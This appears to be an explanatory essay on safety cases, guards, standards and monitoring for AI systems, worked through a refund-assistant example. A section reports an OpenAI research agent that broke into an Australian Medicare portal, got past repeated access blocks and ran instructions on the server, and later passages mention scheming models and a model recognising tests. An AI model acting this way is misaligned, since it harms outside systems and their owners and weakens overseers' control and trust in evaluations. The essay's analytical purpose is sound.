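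In a car, a false alarm can be dangerous. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine a car whose main system correctly identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The simple backup guard detects only an obstruction and brakes hard. A tighter rule would catch more dangers but cause more sudden stops. They suggest using several simple guards, each suited to particular conditions, such as radar with emergency braking in traffic and longer-range cameras with speed control on a motorway. Another component then has to recognise the conditions and select the right guard, so designers need assurance for that component too.

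A guard also needs a safe fallback, and there may not be one. The drone can brake and hover, but Cruise's taxi dragged a woman along the road when it pulled over as a precaution. Refusing to pay may protect the shop but harm a customer who is owed £300 and needs it for rent. The natural fallback is to pass the case to staff, which works only if there are enough of them. If 3 per cent of a million messages a month each need five minutes of a person's time, that is 2,500 hours of work, or about 16 full-time employees.

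Limits also remove some of the benefits of using a learned system. If the shop made the assistant choose from 20 approved replies, the assistant would never insult anyone or invent a policy. But customers with unusual problems, who gain most from an assistant that can read and write freely, would get a standard reply that doesn't help.

Harms that consist only of words are the hardest to guard against. Suppose the assistant wrongly tells a customer that she has no right to a refund, and she believes it and gives up. The assistant has requested no payment and opened no record it shouldn't have, so the payment code has nothing to check. A guard would have to interpret her complaint, the policy and the reply, which is the same task the assistant got wrong. A learned filter may still catch many such replies, but it can fail on the same difficult messages as the assistant. The shop can't withdraw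 the reply once she has read it, but it can let customers appeal to a person and have staff check a sample of refusals.

### The Medicare portal

A case from June 2026 shows how hard it can be to define the limits of an agent's authority. An internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then got into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

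OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, that the model had got the server to carry out instructions sent through its public reporting interface. The model had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records or deleted anything. The AI Incident Database's *Services Australia* page adds that the model reportedly got past repeated access blocks.

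The obvious limits would not have covered this. A list of permitted websites might well have included the portal, since it publishes the kind of statistics the agent was looking for. Read-only access would not have been enough either if it still let the agent query live sites. An agent has to send a website a request to get statistics from it, and on this server a request could do more than retrieve data. A guard that allows ordinary requests and blocks harmful ones depends on accurate information about how somebody else's server will respond, just as the car's guard depends on an accurate picture of the road.

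A firmer limit would have been to give the agent saved copies of web pages and no connection to the live internet. That would have protected the portal whatever the agent tried, as long as the isolation held, but the agent couldn't have seen any figures that nobody had saved. According to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the incident happened during internal training and evaluation. Missing data probably matters less there than it would to a shop that needs today's parcel tracking.

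The right limit also depends on the task. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a cyber security agency, described an OpenAI test of hacking ability in which models accessed Hugging Face, a platform used by AI researchers. In a hacking test, the developer can list beforehand the machines that the models may attack and block access to the rest, but the block has to withstand models that are good at hacking. In open-ended research, nobody can list every useful site beforehand, because finding them is part of the work.

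OpenAI could have limited the agent's access without removing it entirely, by ending the run as soon as a site refused it access. Simple code can recognise many refusals, but the rule would also have stopped some useful work, because some sites refuse visitors for harmless reasons. If the reports of repeated blocks are right, there were several points at which this rule could have prevented the breach.

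Human approval of every request would hardly have been practical. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, nearly eight weeks after it happened, following a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September. Xinhua's *OpenAI imposes new precautions following breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since added monitoring so that staff can step in immediately and stop training if a model misuses the internet. This is much faster than a review weeks later, but it can only be predicted to work, because the monitoring has to recognise the misuse and staff have to act before the damage is done.

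Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that whether one of its models could breach water, gas or oil facilities would depend on the security of those facilities. The owners of such facilities can't set the permissions of every AI agent that might reach their systems. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* predicts that advanced AI will continue to behave in ways that are "difficult to predict, monitor and control". Its advice to agencies includes reducing their old technology and limiting the number of systems that face the internet. Taking a system off the internet prevents any outside agent from reaching it that way, including agents whose developers have set no limits.

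## Building the argument that a system is safe enough

Even if the shop has proved its payment code correct, checked a sample of the assistant's decisions and arranged for staff to handle the riskiest cases, someone still has to decide whether that is enough. A safety case sets out the reasoning behind such a decision so that other people can check it. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and by 2014 about three-quarters of the country's military aircraft had safety cases written in one widely used notation.

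### Claims, argument and evidence

A claim is a statement that is true or false, such as "the assistant rarely pays refunds it shouldn't". Evidence is something people have observed, measured or proved, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Most safety cases divide one top claim into subclaims, and keep dividing those until evidence can directly support each one.

It is easy to present test evidence for a safety claim and leave out the argument connecting the two. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template that goes straight from test evidence to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without giving the reasoning. If staff recheck 2,000 of the assistant's refunds and find none wrong, it doesn't follow that wrong refunds will be rare next month. The argument has to state the assumptions behind any test that finds no errors,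 such as that the sample was random and that the reviewers could recognise a wrong refund.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also lists scope, the conditions in which the case holds, as a component. Bloomfield and Rushby want a strong case to be indefeasible, which roughly means that no new information would overturn it. Nobody can promise that for a learned system, but whoever writes the case can look for defeaters and record them in advance. Defeaters are observations that would show a claim or a step in the argument to be wrong.

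### A safety case for the refund assistant

Suppose the shop has tried the assistant on a small random share of its customers. It now makes this top claim about February, when it expects 100,000 automatic refunds (those paid without a member of staff):

*On UK orders not marked as gifts, with the model, instructions and tools used in the trial, the expected cost of wrong automatic refunds is at most £15,000 for the month, and fewer than one refusal in 100 will be wrong and still uncorrected after a week.*

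| Subclaim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| No automatic refund exceeds £100 or the price paid, and the money goes only to the original card | A computer-checked proof of the payment code, and a check that the assistant has no other way to pay | A payment outside these limits, or another route to money, such as gift vouchers |
| At most 0.15 per cent of automatic refunds are wrong | Staff rechecked 2,000 random refunds from the trial and found none wrong | Too many wrong refunds in a later sample, or proof that the reviewers miss some errors |
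| Fewer than 1 per cent of refusals are wrong and uncorrected after a week | Staff reviewed 300 random refusals a week after the assistant sent them and found none | Customers who were owed money but gave up without appealing |

The two percentages are the 3/*n* limits for a clean test. The argument for the first half of the top claim is then a multiplication:

100,000 × 0.0015 × £100 = £15,000.

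The £100 comes from the payment code, so the sample alone would not limit the loss. Each of the two sampled subclaims has 95 per cent confidence, so the shop can have only 90 per cent confidence that both limits hold, unless it knows more about how the two kinds of error are related.

The trial involved ordinary customers, so the argument doesn't cover attacks. The case also doesn't cover insulting replies or leaked addresses, which need their own claims.

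Somebody also has to decide whether these limits are acceptable. The shop can accept a loss of £15,000 for itself, but if it refuses 20,000 requests a month, up to 200 customers may lose money they are owed. Feakins and colleagues think that regulators, users and developers should all have a say in how much risk remains. British safety law requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the expense or effort of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If staff can review a refusal in two minutes, reviewing all 20,000 would take about 670 hours and prevent up to 200 wrongful refusals, which is more than three hours of work for each one. To justify leaving the refusals unreviewed under this principle, the shop would have to show that this much work is grossly disproportionate to one customer's lost refund.

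### Four claims that sound alike

*What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* imagines a charity whose AI agent handles donors' records and has gone through 10,000 tests without leaking any. People might make four different claims on the strength of this:

- **No failure was seen.** This describes what happened in the tests. It is true as long as the records are accurate, even if the tests were easy.
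- **The agent passed the test.** This adds that someone chose the tests and a pass mark. It is only as informative as that choice. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o, for example, did well on evaluations that didn't measure sycophancy.
- **Failures in use will be rare.** This is a prediction, so it comes with a margin of error and with the assumptions behind any clean test.
- **Failure is impossible.** No number of tests can show this. It needs a proof, or a restriction that holds whatever the model outputs.

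Taking away the agent's access to donors' records would make it impossible for the agent to leak their details. An instruction not to reveal them would not, because it is only more text that influences the model's output.

In the shop's safety case, the subclaim about payment limits is that a failure is impossible, which holds only if the proof matches the running code. The other two subclaims are predictions that failures will be rare. If a supplier advertises "10,000 tests, no leaks", a buyer should ask which of the four claims the supplier will defend.

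### When developers discover what a system does

Conventional safety cases start from a specification, list the ways the system could cause harm, and show that the design deals with each one. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) reviews 112 studies and proposes ways to adapt the method to systems whose abilities developers discover only after training.

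Their first change is to make the top claim conditional, for example "the system is safe for these tasks, in this context, under these controls". Testing then becomes part of the argument instead of a final check. When testers find a new hazard, the developers work out its cause, add a safeguard, measure how often the failure still happens, and record all of this in the case. If testers found that the refund assistant obeys instructions hidden in courier pages, the shop would add a subclaim about those pages, with its own evidence.

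Lee and colleagues also describe arguments for three common situations. If a system keeps changing, the developer compares each version with the last and makes sure they can return to it. If regulators or managers have set several numerical limits, the developer explains how the limits fit together and what happens when they conflict. If nobody knows the right answers, the developer argues that the system is no worse than what people used before.

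Lee and colleagues illustrate the last of these with a government pilot in which OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one of two people who score companies' bids for contracts. On 200 made-up bids, the inconsistency between two human reviewers averaged 3.0 per cent, compared with 2.8 per cent between a human and the model. They conclude that the new process is no worse and perhaps slightly better. But if these figures are shares of bids, the difference is less than half a bid out of 200, so it can't show an improvement. The figures also measure only agreement between reviewers, which would be high if the model had the same biases as the human reviewer.

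Feakins and colleagues object more generally to safety cases for advanced AI that rest on how a finished system behaves. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that the absence of crashes in testing is only part of the evidence. They want the safety case to begin before training, for instance with the decision whether to remove text on chemical and biological weapons from the training data, and to continue until the developer retires the system.

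A record of such decisions would improve most AI safety cases, since it can reveal hazards that no test covers. But it reveals less about a learned system than about an engine, because engineers know how the shape of a blade affects the stress on it, whereas developers had to discover by experiment that training on bad advice about cars could make a model recommend robbing a bank. Development records are therefore most useful for hazards that someone has already thought of, and developers still need tests to look for the rest. A further difficulty for the shop is that its supplier holds most of these records.

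### Where the system ends and what counts as harm

In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Austin Long (2026) doubts that anyone knows how to apply these methods to highly capable AI systems. Long is a doctoral student in the safety assurance community at the University of York, which helped to develop many of the methods.

An engineer starts a safety case by drawing a boundary around the system, usually enclosing the parts that the designer controls. If the boundary is too small, nobody deals with some of the risks, and if it is too large, the designer has to answer for risks that nobody can control. The engineer also has to define what counts as harm and the environment in which the claim applies. Long argues that doing this for a highly capable AI system immediately runs into unsolved scientific problems in agent foundations, the field that studies what an agent is and how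 it can reason and act. *Embedded Agency as a Lens on LLM Systems* explains that one of the field's topics is agents that are part of the environment they reason about.

When OpenAI's models got into the Hugging Face platform during a hacking test, it was unclear what counted as the agent. Autio (2026), in *Agent-Boundary Uncertainty*, asks whether it was the model's weights, one running copy, a copy with its memory and tools, or the whole group of copies. According to Autio, runs that were supposed to be independent shared what they had discovered. A safety case based on testing one copy at a time would have missed whatever the copies could do together.

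Defining harm is also difficult. Feakins and colleagues cite an influential proposal that focuses on catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. They ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when it could cause that much damage, and who decides. Extinction also raises a mathematical problem. Engineers usually combine the probability of a harm with its severity. If they treat the severity of extinction as infinite, any probability above zero gives an infinite risk, so a safeguard that only makes extinction less likely doesn't reduce the calculated risk. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the "reasonably practicable" principle eases this problem, but it seems to me that the problem returns in another form, because no cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite benefit.

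Engineers reply that people can still make bounded claims now, and can check them without a theory of agency. For the shop, the system boundary includes the model, its instructions and tools, the payment code and the staff who review its decisions. The harms are lost money and unpaid customers.

The reply works as long as something other than the model enforces the bounds, as the payment code does for the shop. OpenAI's research agent, by contrast, was assigned to study medical spending and ended up inside an Australian government server. A safety case limited to "research using public statistics" would have stopped applying when the agent entered that server, just when it was needed. Developers of a capable agent therefore need separate evidence that it will stay within its scope, and this evidence becomes harder to provide as the agent gets better at finding ways out. Long's objection leaves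 the refund case intact, but it limits how far developers can extend the same method.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines what a safety case for a much more capable system would need. Developers would train the system through a game of debate. They would then have to show that the system has become good at the game, that being good at it implies being mostly honest, that the system won't become much less honest in use, and that its users can tolerate some errors. The paper also identifies research problems that would have to be solved before the argument was compelling.

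### What standards and laws require

The older standards assume that developers can specify a system's behaviour beforehand. Under IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems (second edition, 2010), engineers work out how much a safety function must reduce a risk. The required reduction determines which of four safety integrity levels applies, each with a target failure rate and recommended development methods. DO-178C, published in 2011, requires developers of aircraft software to trace requirements to code and tests. For the more critical software, they must also show that their tests have exercised the structure of the code. That check would reveal little about a neural network, because a single input runs nearly every line of the code that multiplies its weights.

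Standards for automated driving deal more directly with incomplete prediction. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, as in the Cruise collision. It classifies situations as known or unknown, and as hazardous or harmless. Developers who follow it shrink the known and unknown hazardous groups until the remaining risk is acceptable. UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a full safety case for an autonomous vehicle, with independent assessment and indicators that the developer tracks while the vehicle is in use. The developer chooses the technology and the tests.

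ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance for the learned components of road vehicles, including on monitoring their performance throughout their life. It assumes that engineers have already analysed the safety of the whole vehicle. *What's Really Different with AI?* points out that the standard doesn't explain how to connect that analysis to the performance of a learned component, such as a pedestrian detector's accuracy. The paper also notes that systems which keep learning on the road may have to meet other requirements.

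The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, published a second version of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024. In it, EASA asks developers for "learning assurance", which means defining the conditions a learned component must handle, justifying the choice of training data, and checking how well the trained model performs on new data from those conditions. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leaves more autonomous ones for later. In November 2025 EASA proposed formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

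The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. The manufacturer writes a predetermined change control plan, which describes the future changes, the method for testing each one, and their likely effects on patients. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Congress created this route in 2022, and in December 2024 the FDA issued final guidance for devices that use AI. The approach suits changes that the manufacturer can describe in advance, such as retraining a scan reader on images from a new scanner. Such a plan would be much harder to write for the refund assistant's next model, because even the supplier can't list everything that will be different.

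The EU's AI Act has the broadest requirements, but the main ones for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. This amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products. For machinery, the Commission will instead write the AI requirements into the machinery rules, as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* explains. The refund assistant probably falls outside all these groups.

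Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and perform consistently throughout its life. Its provider must state the level of accuracy in the instructions, make the system as resilient to errors as possible, and protect it against attacks such as the poisoning of its training data. The article sets no numerical thresholds and leaves the Commission to encourage the development of ways to measure accuracy and robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal difficulties and shortcomings in these provisions.

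Article 15 also requires the provider of a system that keeps learning after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence its later inputs. This would cover a recruitment system that learns from its own past rejections. It would less clearly cover the goodwill payments that grow each month because customers learn what to ask for, since that feedback loop need not involve any bias.

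The 2026 amendment also makes foreseeability a legal test. It prohibits AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The ban extends to systems intended for other purposes if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has no reasonable safeguards.

### Monitoring, restriction and withdrawal

A safety case written before release contains predictions, and using the system shows whether they were right. A recital of the AI Act gives this as a reason for monitoring systems after release, especially those that continue to learn. Yet Lee and colleagues found that at most 10 per cent of the studies they reviewed connected the claims in a safety case to monitoring.

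The shop could make this connection by having staff recheck 500 random automatic refunds a week. If 0.15 per cent are wrong, as the safety case allows, a weekly sample will contain 0.75 wrong refunds on average, and four or more only about one week in 140. If the true rate has risen to 1 per cent, it will contain four or more nearly three weeks in four. Four is therefore a reasonable alarm level, because false alarms will be rare and an increase this large will usually be detected within a fortnight.

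Clean samples also strengthen the case. After four weeks of checks that find no wrong refund, the shop has 4,000 clean checks including the trial, and the limit on expected losses falls from £15,000 to £7,500 a month. This holds only if the assistant and its customers haven't changed in the meantime.

The shop should decide how to respond before it sees any results, when nobody is yet under pressure to explain them away:

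| Observation | Response |
|---|---|
| A payment outside the code's limits | Stop all automatic refunds |
| Four or more wrong refunds in a weekly sample | Have staff approve every refund until they find the cause |
| A sudden run of refunds for similarly worded messages | Send such messages to staff and look for an attack |
| A new model from the supplier | Return to a trial with a small share of customers |

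Restricting the assistant is enough if the shop can identify the affected cases and send them elsewhere. The shop should withdraw it if it can't identify those cases, or if the failure undermines something the rest of the argument depends on. A payment outside the limits is such a failure, because the £15,000 figure assumes that no wrong refund exceeds £100.

Withdrawing a system also has to be practical. OpenAI could restore the previous version of GPT-4o in about a day. If the shop has dismissed the staff who used to handle refunds, it can't return to processing them by hand. Handling 100,000 refunds a month at two minutes each would take more than 3,300 hours, the work of about 21 full-time employees. A shop without those staff will be tempted to keep a faulty assistant running.

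Providers of high-risk systems will also have to report serious incidents to the authorities. According to the law firm CMS, they must do so as soon as they establish that the system caused the incident, and generally within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The deadline helps only if the provider notices the incident. OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to document its agent's breach of the Medicare portal.

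### What developers publish and outsiders can check

The developers of the most capable models already publish some of the material for a safety case. Feakins and colleagues point to system cards, which report a model's test results and safeguards, and to safety frameworks, in which companies commit to stronger protection as their models become more dangerous. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their frameworks.

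According to *Safety cases for frontier AI*, such frameworks contain an implicit argument that the model can't cause a catastrophe because tests show it lacks the necessary abilities. Once a model has those abilities, the developer has to show instead that its safeguards work. Feakins and colleagues give the example of a training method that OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, used to cut the rate of scheming from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. They suggest that the developer might accept the remaining scheming as residual risk. But that assumes the measured rate applies to real use, which is doubtful if the model can recognise tests for scheming, as GPT-5.2 could.

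Someone with only the system card and the public model can check whether the conclusions follow from the reported results and repeat some of the tests. They usually can't inspect the training data, users' conversations or the model's full written reasoning. Assessors with more access can test claims that the public can't. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, tested a Claude model before release with its safeguards switched off, which helps separate what the model can do from what the safeguards prevent.

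Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited assessors check whether the evidence in a safety case is authentic and the argument complete. They also propose a registry that keeps each approved version. Independent checking matters because a developer has an interest in its system being judged safe. *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases?* reports the worry that people asked to argue that a system is safe will reason towards that conclusion. It also quotes the researcher Joshua Clymer, who says that working on safety cases has improved his understanding, for example of problems too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in use.

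One proposed remedy is a separate "risk case" that argues the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues reply that British defence authorities have already considered and rejected risk cases, which their inventors meant to replace safety cases. An assessor can achieve much of the same result by searching for defeaters in the developer's own safety case.

An assessor could check most of the shop's safety case by running the proof checker again, having other staff repeat a sample of the 2,000 reviews, and phoning customers who never appealed. The assessor would still depend on the supplier to know whether the model in use is the one the shop tested. The shop should therefore try to get a contract that lets it stay on a fixed version and requires the supplier to give notice before any change.
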